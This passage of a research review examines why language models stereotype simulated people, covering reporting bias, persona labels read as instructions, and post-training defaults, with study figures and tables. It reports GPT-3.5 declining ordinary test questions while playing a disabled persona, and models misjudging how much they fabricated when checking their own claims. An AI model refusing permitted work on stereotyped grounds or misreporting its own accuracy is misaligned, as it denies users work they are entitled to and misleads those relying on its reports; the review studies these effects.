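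Some real models come fairly close to the ideal on one measure. The same researchers had base models write the next message in conversations from Reddit and from two collections of chatbot logs, and compared the results with what people had written. They used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two collections of text match. The models, from the Mistral and Qwen families, scored between 0.95 and 0.97. Assadi's conclusion about crude stereotypes is specifically about base models, and these scores make it doubtful as a general rule but don't refute it. The models were continuing real conversations, not working from a persona description, and a collection of messages can match human writing overall even if the French people in it are all alike.

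So missing detail makes a stereotype possible, but something else must cause it. A chat model may treat any fact in its prompt as relevant to its answers, or post-training may have narrowed the range of people it produces. The cause may also be reporting bias, which comes from the training text and would therefore affect even a base model that predicts that text perfectly.

### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives two examples, citing a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme. Plane crashes appear far more often in the news than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. Writers also seldom mention that grass is green, because everyone knows it. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces such omissions to the philosopher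 Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, a principle of conversation under which people don't usually state the obvious. It also found that, in large collections of text, writers mention an object's colour less often if the object has one typical colour.

The same thing could happen with human writers. A novelist or journalist writing about a woman with a French mother will often leave out the mother's nationality unless it matters to the story. It would matter in a story about a vineyard, a homesick cook or a dinner in Lyon, but it probably wouldn't come up in one about a tax audit.

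Bayes' rule shows where this enters the formula. The weight on each character is

P(character | description) ∝ P(description | character) × P(character)

and P(description | character) depends on how often writers mention the described fact when they write about someone like that.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 women who are half French, 100 of whom are keen on wine. Suppose also that writers mention the French ancestry of 80 of the wine lovers, because it suits the story, but of only 90 of the other 900 women.

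| | Women in the text | Text mentions that she is half French |
|---|---|---|
| Keen on wine | 100 | 80 |
| Not keen on wine | 900 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 |
| Share keen on wine | 10% | 47% |

The model can learn what "half French" implies only from the 170 women in the last column, 80 of whom (47%) love wine. A base model that predicted these texts perfectly would therefore make almost half of its half-French women wine lovers, when the true share is 10%. This can happen even if every writer tells the truth. The argument that base models approximate real people depends on the training text being representative, which it isn't in this example.

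Reporting bias can also work against stereotypes. If readers already expect a Frenchwoman to like wine, a writer may not bother to mention it, just as writers don't bother to say that grass is green. A writer is more likely to mention that she can't stand wine. Suppose writers leave the wine out for half of the 80 wine lovers. A love of wine then appears in 40 of 170 cases, or 24%. This is still more than twice the true share, but with different numbers it could fall below 10%. Whether reporting bias strengthens a given stereotype depends on whether writers more often omit the label or the trait.

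Research on reporting bias in language models doesn't settle this, because it has mostly studied objects and events rather than people. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that writers discuss unusual events at length and take ordinary ones for granted, which makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Stronger models may be better at correcting for this bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects. Their results suggest that very large models can overcome at least the kinds of reporting bias that come from which words appear near each other.

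Those were large models for 2022, and current ones are much more capable, so the bias may have shrunk further for facts of this sort. But colour is an easy case, because a banana has one typical colour and some page states it outright. Hardly anyone has written down what share of half-French women talk about wine, and a model would need to get that share right to produce a realistic mixture of people.

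Reporting bias also can't explain a stereotype that appears every time. Even in the example, more than half of the women have no particular interest in wine, so if a model brings up wine in ninety conversations out of a hundred, something else must be contributing.

The example does show why a fuller description might help, even if it never mentions wine. If the description adds that the woman restores motorcycles, and this is true of 5% of the wine lovers and 50% of the others, then 4 wine lovers and 45 others among the 170 women still fit, and the share of wine lovers drops from 47% to 8%. If it instead adds that she grew up in Bordeaux, and this is true of 50% of the wine lovers and 10% of the others, then 40 wine lovers and 9 others fit, and the share rises to 82%. A detail that is equally common in both groups leaves the share at 47%, so adding many such details would not make the character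 any less of a stereotype.

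## Two rival explanations: labels taken as instructions, and defaults set by training

If a half-French character brings up wine in ninety conversations out of a hundred, the model may be treating "half French" as a trait it must show in every answer. The problem would then be what the description states, not what it leaves out. Alternatively, the model may have learned to portray French people this way in post-training.

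### A survey answer becomes an instruction

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) sets out the view that labels act as instructions. The researchers built personas for a simulated social network from answers to the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, turning each answer into a sentence. One persona is a 32-year-old data analyst in California who likes wine tasting and podcasts. Her description includes "You are a strong Democrat", "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020", and a list of the people and organisations she loves and hates.

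A survey asks every respondent for a position on every question but doesn't necessarily record how much they care, so this information can be lost when answers are converted into persona descriptions. Suppose two bus drivers tell an interviewer that they oppose stricter gun laws. One goes to rallies about it, and the other hadn't thought about guns for years until the interviewer asked. Both descriptions get the sentence "You oppose stricter gun laws", and every request to the model includes it, even when the task is only to choose a news story to share.

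Older computer simulations of opinion avoid the problem because the modeller sets the importance of each opinion by hand. In a simple version, an agent's inclination to do something is

inclination = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

where each s is the agent's position on an issue, from −1 to 1, and each w is the weight of that issue in the decision. A survey supplies the positions. When a language model plays the agent, nobody supplies the weights, so the model has to infer them from the prompt. A sentence's presence in a short prompt is itself a reason to think that it matters.

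The conversion can also exaggerate a respondent's position. Respondents rated politicians and organisations from 0 to 100. Following earlier simulations, Michailidis and colleagues wrote "You love" for ratings of 90 or more and "You hate" for ratings of 10 or less. The description of a respondent who gave the National Rifle Association 90 therefore says that they love it, but if they had given it 89, the description wouldn't mention it.

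They call the importance problem one possible explanation of their results, including the finding that removing partisan statements made the simulated network less segregated by party. In a smaller, more direct test, they added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the other half. The personas remained as divided over politics as before. But when the descriptions contained fewer partisan statements, the personas divided more over soccer, though unevenly and never as much as over politics. The main runs used GPT-4o-mini, and three other small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, gave consistent results.

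The test used only one sentence about soccer, so it is weak evidence about whether a life story would help. It does suggest that a statement has more influence when the prompt contains fewer others. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) offers similar evidence. When models simulated real social media users in political debates, more context about a user made the replies more consistent with that user's views, but also more extreme.

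Labels don't control every answer. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight chat models, mostly with 4 to 32 billion parameters, 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each. Across 131 ethical scenarios, a persona's stated political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. When the personas introduced themselves, they mentioned their gender 89% of the time and their country 86%, but their social class only 23%. If the models treated every attribute as an instruction, class would come up far more often.

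The same models greatly exaggerated traits in the description when a question was directly about them. Each description assigned the persona a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits, which a standard questionnaire then measured. For Qwen3-32B, the gap between "high" and "low" personas averaged 13.7 standard deviations, while researchers call a gap of 2 "huge" in people. Because the questionnaire's scale runs from 1 to 5, the gap can't exceed four points, so personas with the same assigned level must typically have differed by less than about 0.3 points. Models seem to treat a label as an instruction mainly when the question makes it relevant, as political surveys constantly do.

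### Identities that depend on the situation

Harry and Feng (2026) go further in *Personas Are Not People*. They argue that a person has several identities, such as employee, parent and friend, and that the situation determines which one is active, whereas a written persona is the same in every situation.

Their example is a city that tests the wording of a flood alert on simulated residents. A real resident might ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. The label "distrusts authorities" is true of that resident, but it applies only to some messengers. The model will predict that no wording works if the persona description includes the label, and that every wording works if the description omits it.

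Harry and Feng write behaviour as a function of three things, plus noise:

behaviour = f(stable traits, active identity, situation) + noise

A fixed description supplies the traits and the question supplies the situation, but neither specifies which identity is active. Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that a model prompted this way cannot reproduce the part of behaviour that is specific to a person in a situation, however long the description or large the model. If that is right, adding detail to the description of Ray Pruitt, the bus driver from Toledo, will not enable a model to reproduce that part of his behaviour.

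The obvious reply is to add the missing information to the description. "She ignores texts from the city but trusts her neighbours" is a fixed sentence, and a model can combine it with the situation to get the right behaviour. Harry and Feng accept that a model may work out the active identity by itself, but they object that nothing in the design guarantees a result specific to this person. The proof therefore counts more against the usual descriptions, which list traits without saying when they apply, than against rich ones. Their alternative, which selects an identity for each situation before the model answers, is still unproven. In their tests, every system, including theirs, produced almost no person-specific signal.

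### Defaults set by training

The third explanation puts the problem in the chat model's default character, which a persona description can only partly displace. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, show why even mild preferences among the people who rate a model's replies can produce a narrow default. In a common form of post-training, the ideal result is

P(reply after training) ∝ P(reply before training) × exp(β × reward)

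where β is larger when developers allow the model to move further from the base model.

Suppose a base model expresses each of two opposing views half the time, and 55% of raters prefer view A. A common way of turning such comparisons into rewards makes A's reward higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The odds of A after training are (55/45) raised to the power β.

| β | Share of replies that express view A |
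|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 20 | 98% |

A slight majority among the raters has become near unanimity in the model.

A model with a narrow default may still be able to play someone else, so Dierking and colleagues tested the default and this ability separately. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, for example one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama-3.1 model and a Gemma-4 model to favour one side. With the simplest training method, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics excluded from the training.

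The researchers also described the opposite value in the prompt and told the models to answer by it. All three could do this at first, but they got worse as training went on. When they failed, they gave the answer they had been trained to give, whichever value the prompt described. Refusal accounted for only a small share of the failures. Mostly, the models could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the opposite value. Brief training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged.

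If the same thing happens in ordinary chat models, no persona description will make them good at playing people whose values their training discouraged. But this training was deliberately one-sided, and real post-training combines many aims. Some of the models could also still argue for the opposing view in their own words after they began failing the multiple-choice version.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied ordinary post-training in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from each stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The standard chat version kept 34% of the base model's diversity, and a version trained to reason before answering kept 38%. Copies that skipped the earlier stages of post-training and went through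 only reinforcement learning kept 93%.

The reasoning version lost most of its diversity at the first stage, when it learned from the outputs of just two other models. On a set of conversations about contested topics, its loss reached 78%. Turning off the reasoning didn't restore the diversity. So how much a chat model narrows, and when, seems to depend on the training data as well as the method. The measure may overstate how much the range of opinions shrank, because it also picks up phrasing and tone, and the reasoning version's answers on contested topics still often contradicted each other.

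Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, found that training leaves chat models with a mostly supportive, reassuring character that respects the person's own judgement. They used a language model to sort replies to people asking for advice on Reddit into five approaches, including this one. In Olmo-3-7B, it rose from 26.9% of replies in the base model to 74.0% in the chat model. It made up 91.3% to 99.8% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since overtaken by newer models, compared with 46.2% of replies from people. Using other judge models changed the size of the gap but not its direction.

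These models had no persona to play, so the figures describe only the default character. Kumar and colleagues also gave the Olmo chat model scores describing how a human adviser had approached the same problem. When the scores called for a constructive challenge, the model produced at least one across six attempts only 21.7% of the time. That was about three times its rate without the scores, but the model still followed its default in most cases. Developers also have reason to want this default, since experienced advice-givers rated the chat model's replies above those of models trained to imitate the Reddit users.

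### Base and chat models given the same persona

If post-training is the cause, a base model should do better with the same persona description. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their chat versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. Each model answered in its own words, sometimes as a member of one of six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants or people with high incomes, and sometimes with no group stated. A judge model then matched the answers to the survey's options.

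They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. It is 0 when the simulated and real answers have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. They also used it to compare groups with each other. In the last two columns of this table, 1 would mean that the simulated groups differed as much as the real ones.

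| Model | Error, base | Error, chat | Group differences, base | Group differences, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.70 | 2.06 |

The base models made the groups too similar, and the chat models made them about twice as different as they are. The base models were much more accurate overall, but they hardly improved on the error of 0.271 that comes from treating all four options as equally likely. They did better on a second measure that gives credit for near misses.

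The chat models' exaggeration doesn't come from ignorance about the groups. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the Olmo-3-32B chat model to estimate the percentages directly, its error was only 0.185, less than half its error when it spoke as members of the groups. It knew roughly how Democrats vary but didn't reproduce that variation when playing them. Claude Opus 4.6, the only model from a leading lab in the comparison, estimated more accurately, with an error of 0.142. Nobody could test its base model because the leading labs don't release theirs.

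Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a chat model playing a Democrat is an assistant playing a Democrat, so the same assistant character shapes every persona. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes outputs less random. For example, suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, a distance of 0.2. If the model always gives each group's most common answer, all its Democrats say yes and all its Republicans say no, and the distance becomes 1. If the real figures are 70% and 60%, both simulated groups always say yes and the difference disappears. Less randomness can therefore reduce variation within each group and exaggerate the gap between groups, without any stereotyped belief about either.

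*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for simulating people with base models. Base models have a mixture of voices, while developers train chat models to have the single voice of a helpful agent because users want consistent answers. Chat models also predict human writing less well. On Reddit text, their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts each token) was typically 50% to 100% higher than the base models'.

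Finally, Moon and colleagues argue that post-training weakens or removes negative traits in the people chat models portray. They call this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. They cite a 2025 paper by Li, Chen, Namkoong and Peng, in which simulated elections drifted to the left as models wrote more of each persona's details. The personas contained few words about hardship, social difficulties or bad experiences. Li and co-authors blamed language models in general, but Moon and colleagues blame chat models specifically.

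They overstate the case when they write that base models "exactly model" the voices of billions of users. Reporting bias also affects base models, and Moon and colleagues themselves warn of larger errors for minority groups. The higher perplexity may also arise partly because a chat model predicts by default that it will be writing as an assistant, not because it can't write as anyone else.

Their experiments used only the base versions of Mistral-Small 24B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen-2.5 72B, so they don't compare base and chat models directly. In one replication of a 2019 study, personas divided money between themselves and a stranger from their own or the opposing party. Real Democrats gave their own side 2.46 more on average, and real Republicans 2.33 more. When the description contained only demographic labels, the gap was smaller than the human one for both parties, in all three models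 and all three formats tested. In replications of other studies, label-only personas sometimes exaggerated group differences, so base models don't always understate them.

Base and chat models are hard to compare cleanly. Xiao and colleagues left base models out because they can't reliably follow a persona instruction, so a failure to play the role could be mistaken for an effect of skipping post-training. Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided this problem by giving base models an interview transcript that established the speaker's group, while instructing chat models to simulate a member of it, but this meant that the form of the description differed as well as the model. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that an interview format reduced stereotyped self-descriptions in every model it tested, so some of the base models' advantage may come from the format.

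### Where the explanations agree and where they differ

A model might take labels as instructions because post-training taught it to follow instructions. In that case, the labels explanation is partly a special case of the defaults explanation. But Michailidis and colleagues give a more general reason, the tendency of language models to produce text consistent with their input. Base models have this tendency too, so replacing the chat model with a base model might weaken the effect without removing it.

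Defaults are also compatible with missing detail. Post-training can be understood as giving the assistant and similar characters a large share of the weight in the weighted average over characters, which a thin description does little to shift. Lu and colleagues found some support for this when they recorded chat models' internal activity as the models played 275 roles. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. Pushing the activity slightly away from the assistant made the models more willing to adopt a role completely. Activity in Gemma 2's base model varied along nearly the same main dimensions, which suggests that post-training selects a region that pretraining had already created. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models to that region only loosely, so a good description should still have some effect.

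All three causes could affect a single answer. Asked about his Saturday, Ray might watch football because the model has little other information about him, complain about Democrats because the prompt labels him a Republican, and end on a warm remark about community because chat models tend to end that way. The explanations differ more clearly in the remedies they suggest and in what they predict will happen when a researcher changes one thing and leaves the rest alone.

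| Change | If detail is missing | If labels act as instructions | If training sets defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add individuating detail | Answers become less stereotyped, at least on questions the detail bears on | The label keeps its influence, and the new detail may become a theme of its own, with accordions in every answer | The character's facts change, but its views and manner stay close to the default |
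| Remove a label | The model knows less, so answers match the real person less well | Exaggeration linked to that label falls, and answers may match the real person better | Answers move towards the default character |
| Give the same facts in another form, such as a name, a conversation or an interview | Little changes, because the information is the same | Stereotyping falls if the new form reads less like an order | Little changes, unless the new form makes the text less like an assistant's conversation |
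| Replace a chat model with its base model | Stereotypes remain, because the description is as thin as before | Exaggeration falls if it depends on training to follow instructions | Answers vary more, and the assistant's views and manner fade |

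## What models assume about a person from a few facts

Researchers who counted the details that models add to thin descriptions found that some are stereotyped, but many have no obvious link to the person's group. All three explanations assume that the additions are stereotyped.

### Early measurements

The first studies used descriptions that contained little besides a group label. For *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 self-descriptions covering 15 combinations of race and gender. They then searched each group's texts for distinctive words, with White people and men as the comparison groups. Each word gets a score:

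z = (log odds in the group's texts − log odds in the comparison texts) / standard error

A word is distinctive of a group if its z-score, the difference in log odds divided by the standard error, is above 1.96. Suppose "heritage" makes up 40 of 10,000 words about one group and 5 of 10,000 about the comparison group. The log odds differ by about 2.08 and the standard error is about 0.47, so the z-score is about 4.4. The full method also adjusts for how common the word is across all the texts.

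Distinctive words included "petite" for Asian women, "curvaceous" for Latina women and "resilience" for Black women, and none of the leading words was negative in tone. GPT-4's texts also contained more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than people's answers to the same prompt did, but only flattering ones, such as "tall" and "athletic".

A word can pass this test without being a stereotype. People who describe themselves as Black will mention coiled hair more often than people who describe themselves as White, and a high z doesn't show whether a model mentions it too often.

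Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed a stricter test, for caricature. GPT-4 wrote forum comments and interview answers as 14 kinds of people, such as a woman, a conservative or an 80-year-old, and also as an unspecified "person". A caricature has to meet two conditions. One is individuation, which means that a simple classifier can tell the persona's texts from those of the unspecified person. The other is exaggeration:

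exaggeration = (s(persona and topic) − s(topic only)) / (s(persona only) − s(topic only))

The score s measures how far a text leans towards the persona's typical vocabulary and away from the topic's. A score of 0 means the text reads like anybody's comment on the topic, and 1 means it reads as if the persona had been given no topic.

Every persona passed the individuation test. In the forum comments, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. When the topic was computers and electronics, for example, the nonbinary persona wrote mostly about identity. Caricature was highest on broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and declined as the topic became more specific. That fits the idea that a label has more influence when the prompt contains little else.

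A text can have a low caricature score and still be stereotyped. When given no topic, GPT-4 had its woman persona praise her new vacuum cleaner, yet that persona had one of the lowest scores.

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) looked for stereotypes in test scores instead of wording. They assigned 19 identities to four models and gave them 24 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. In 58% of the disabled persona's errors, the model declined to answer, often giving the disability as the reason. Yet when asked directly who was better at maths, the same model replied that physical disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability.

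The instructions may have encouraged this, since one told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities". But when models got the same instructions with a persona described only as "a human", they scored about as well as with no persona, so the identity label must have contributed. GPT-4 Turbo was the least affected of the four models, but its scores still fell on at least one test for 42% of the identities. All four are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

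### Three facts about a user

Sun and colleagues used MirageBench, a set of 150 invented users, to test what a model does with a little specific information about a person, which a prompt that gives only a label can't show. Each user has a profile of 15 attributes, but the model sees only three facts in the user's own words. One user works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee.

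For each user, 12 models carried out six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present and describing the user's home. The models ranged from small ones such as Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the responses and classified each as grounded, reasonable, stereotyped or fabricated. A person who labelled 400 of the claims without seeing Claude Opus 4.7's labels agreed with it on 89.8% of them.

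On average, 25.9% of a model's claims were grounded, about 32.5% reasonable, 10.5% stereotyped and 31.1% fabricated. Suppose Ray Pruitt, the invented bus driver, tells an assistant that he drives a bus in Toledo, spent Sunday repairing an accordion, and has a daughter whose car insurance has gone up. If the assistant then makes 20 claims about him in these proportions, the result might look like this.

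| Class | Claims out of 20 | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 5 | He repairs accordions |
| Reasonable | 7 | He is good with his hands |
| Stereotyped | 2 | He likes a beer after his shift |
| Fabricated | 6 | He keeps a brass lamp beside his armchair |

By this count, models invent claims roughly three times as often as they stereotype. Sun and colleagues call the two combined "over-inference". It averaged 41.6% of claims, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B.

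The models that over-inferred less mostly fabricated less, but they didn't stereotype less. GPT-4o-mini fabricated 38.0% of its claims and stereotyped in 7.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fabricated 23.8% and stereotyped in 11.3%. Newer models may therefore invent less about their users but stereotype no less.

The task made more difference than the model.

| Task | Stereotyped | Fabricated | Over-inference |
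|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a recommendation letter | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Guess what stresses the user most | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a $100 birthday present | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

Three facts about climbing, coffee and a cat are not enough to describe a stranger's home, so a model that attempts it has to guess. The scoring counts those guesses as over-inference even when the request made them unavoidable, which partly explains the high figure for homes. A present is easier to choose from the facts, since a climber can probably use a chalk bag.

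The models guessed much less when Sun and colleagues asked them only to list what they could infer about the user. The judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences incorrect. This suggests that the models can often distinguish evidence from guesswork, and that they guess in other tasks because those tasks call for it.

Asking a model to check its own work afterwards is less reliable. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge classed 48.7% of them that way. Kimi-K2.5 classed 58.2% of its own claims as over-inference, compared with the judge's 43.1%. The models that classed the smallest share of their claims as over-inference tended to have the largest share by the judge's count, although 12 models are too few to establish this firmly.

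Models can also keep a guess after the user gives evidence against it. In a small pilot with two users, the models updated a written memory over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, and it still contained "urban professional lifestyle" after the user had described visiting a big city for the first time. The models had been told to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. That instruction explains some of the growth, but it hardly justifies keeping that entry.

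### People who don't fit the stereotype

Sun and colleagues divided the users into three groups of 50. Stereotypical users match common expectations (e.g. a female nurse who enjoys yoga), counter-stereotypical users go against them (e.g. Derek, a kindergarten teacher who knits and has just lifted 500 pounds), and neutral users do neither.

Over-inference was 44.8% for the stereotypical users, 43.9% for the neutral ones and 37.0% for the counter-stereotypical ones. All 12 models over-inferred less about the counter-stereotypical users than about the stereotypical ones. Most of the difference came from stereotyped claims, which fell from 12.7% to 7.6%, but fabrications also fell, from 32.1% to 29.4%.

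This resembles Fiske and Neuberg's account, in which people pay more attention to someone as an individual when that person doesn't fit a category. The neutral users did almost as badly as the stereotypical ones, which suggests that a fact has to conflict with the stereotype to have much effect.

However, the comparison isn't controlled, because the groups' facts differ in more ways than how well they fit a stereotype. For example, a 500-pound lift gives a model more to write about than a spilt cup of coffee. A better test would keep two facts the same and change only the third. Even for Derek's group, more than a third of the claims had no good support.

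### Whether the inventions are arbitrary

Sun and colleagues conclude that models mainly invent details and only secondarily stereotype, but this conclusion depends on what counts as invention. They counted a model's guess that the software engineer's flat had a "modern, functional design" as a stereotype, because it relies on the user's job. They describe "warm lighting, comfortable seating, a few plants" as pure invention, since nothing links those things to software engineers.

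A warmly lit room with a few plants is a familiar picture from lifestyle magazines and property listings, so a model that gives this room to everybody is repeating something much closer to a trope than to an arbitrary invention. Recommendation letters are a clearer case. The models wrote that users had "mentored junior colleagues" because such letters usually include claims like this, and Sun and colleagues also attribute these fabrications to the conventions of the genre.

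The judge and the human labeller also had trouble telling stereotypes from fabrications, which accounted for 13 of their 41 disagreements. For example, one user knits, keeps a rare parrot and improvises on the piano. A model claimed that this user drinks coffee and sits in coffee houses, which the judge classed as a stereotype and the human labeller as a fabrication.

These disagreements barely change the overall balance. If the human labeller's decisions in the sample applied to all the claims, about 12% would be labelled stereotyped and 34% fabricated. The lack of a class for tropes and defaults matters more.

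Asking the question about the home many times, for users with different jobs, would help show where the plants come from, which MirageBench's averages can't show.

An assistant that tells Ray he owns a brass lamp has made a mistake, but a model speaking as Ray has to invent some furniture if the subject comes up, and a brass lamp is as good as anything else. The 31.1% is therefore not an error rate for simulated people or role-play, and the proportions might be quite different when models speak as someone. For a simulated population, the concern is that the model would give every bus driver the same lamp.

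### Self-descriptions by people and by models

For *A Tale of Two Identities* (2026), Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues collected 756 self-descriptions from 126 people in the United States, who each answered six questions about topics such as their average day and their core values. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, all now old models, then answered the same questions while playing 1,512 personas based on the participants' demographics. Some prompts gave only a race, while the most detailed also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

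The models wrote far more about race than the participants did. The words that distinguished the models' Black personas from their White ones included "Atlanta", "jazz" and "resilience", and the words that distinguished their Hispanic personas from their White ones included "abuela" and "salsa". Words like these appeared even with the most detailed prompts. The participants wrote more about work, family and everyday life, but the Asian participants' distinctive words included "math" and "anime", so real self-descriptions can also match stereotypes.

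The two tasks differed in that every model prompt stated a race, while none of the six questions given to participants mentioned theirs. People also produce stereotypes when a researcher tells them to imagine being another race, so part of the difference in results may come from the instruction.

The instruction can't so easily explain why the models wrote less varied texts about some groups than others. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured how much texts about the same group differed in meaning. Their scores are higher than the published formula allows, so they are useful only for comparison. These are the results when the prompt gave only a race.

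| Group | Diversity, models | Diversity, people |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

The participants varied about equally in every group. The models' White personas came fairly close to that level of variation, but their Asian and American Indian personas varied much less. Across all groups, the fullest prompts closed about a third of the gap between models and people. The added facts were mostly group labels, so this result doesn't show how much details about the individual would help.

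Reporting bias doesn't explain well why the models' White personas said so little about race. American writers often leave a White character's race unstated, as Cheng and colleagues point out, so texts that do call somebody White should tend to be ones in which race matters. A model trained on those texts would make its White personas talk about race a great deal. A likelier explanation is that models already default to a White person when a prompt gives no race, so the label adds almost nothing.

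The models' personas were also more cheerful than the participants. The Hispanic personas' writing averaged 0.81 on an automatic measure of positive tone that runs from −1 to 1, compared with 0.48 for the Hispanic participants' writing. The same sentence can therefore contain both a stereotype prompted by the label, such as a grandmother, and a default warmth that comes from post-training.

### Personas with no group label

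In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires without demographic labels and asked them to describe each person, including race, gender, religion and politics. GPT-4o had produced the answers in an earlier simulation, so there were no real respondents to compare the descriptions with. But all five models received the same answers, so the differences between their descriptions are still informative.

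For the last column of this table, the researchers changed the answers so that every questionnaire had the highest possible score for Psychoticism, a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour.

| Model | Women | White | LGBTQ+ | LGBTQ+, highest Psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 89% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 99% | 30% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 3% | 99% |
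| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 99% | 0.02% | 3% |

When different models were given identical questionnaire answers, the share of people they described as women ranged from none to 91%. Repeated runs of the same model usually differed by only a percentage point or two. Neither the questionnaires nor chance can explain this pattern, so each model seems to have its own default person. That person is usually about 30, lives in a large American city and has a job that requires a good education. None of the models described anyone as Muslim or Jewish.

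When Amidei and colleagues raised the scores for Neuroticism instead, some models produced more women. Women score higher on average in surveys, so this stereotype has some basis. The researchers know of no evidence to justify the change in the table for Psychoticism, and they warn that models may be treating LGBTQ+ people as disordered.

The other changes in GPT-4o's high-Psychoticism personas suggest a stock figure, the bohemian artist who rejects convention, more than a dangerous person. The personas were 98% progressive, up from 35%, and more of them had creative jobs. Llama 3.1 70B produced a different type, as its personas became 94% male and 80% atheist. Both models inferred a person's group from a trait without good evidence, whereas stereotyping usually means inferring a trait from a group.

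Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, found similar inferences in conversation when they tested three small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They simulated users who asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some of which are stereotypically linked to a group. A user might say that miso soup is a favourite food.

The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to find out what group the model associated with the user. After six rounds about stereotypically Asian interests, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral rounds. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

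When the user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of their answers. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5, which answered a direct question fairly but showed a stereotype in its behaviour. Asking a model directly about a group is therefore a poor way to test it for stereotypes.

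The probe may detect Asia in the model's internal activity only because the conversation is about miso soup, not because the model treats the user as Asian. Llama's story shows that the association can affect what a model writes, but a probe result of 98.8% doesn't mean that Gemma would act on the association 98.8% of the time.

Stating the user's identity helped but didn't always override stereotypes. When users introduced themselves as White and then discussed interests stereotypical of another race, the probe more often classified Gemma's user as a member of that other race. Omitting Ray's race from his description therefore won't necessarily prevent racial stereotyping, since his hobbies could still suggest a race.

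### Changing the persona

If a default character supplies much of what a persona description leaves out, assigning a different persona should change the writing less than one might expect. *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias* (Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli, 2025) compared 11 personas, including a socialist, a conservative and a member of Generation Z, with a generic assistant. It used six Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, which are well behind the current leaders.

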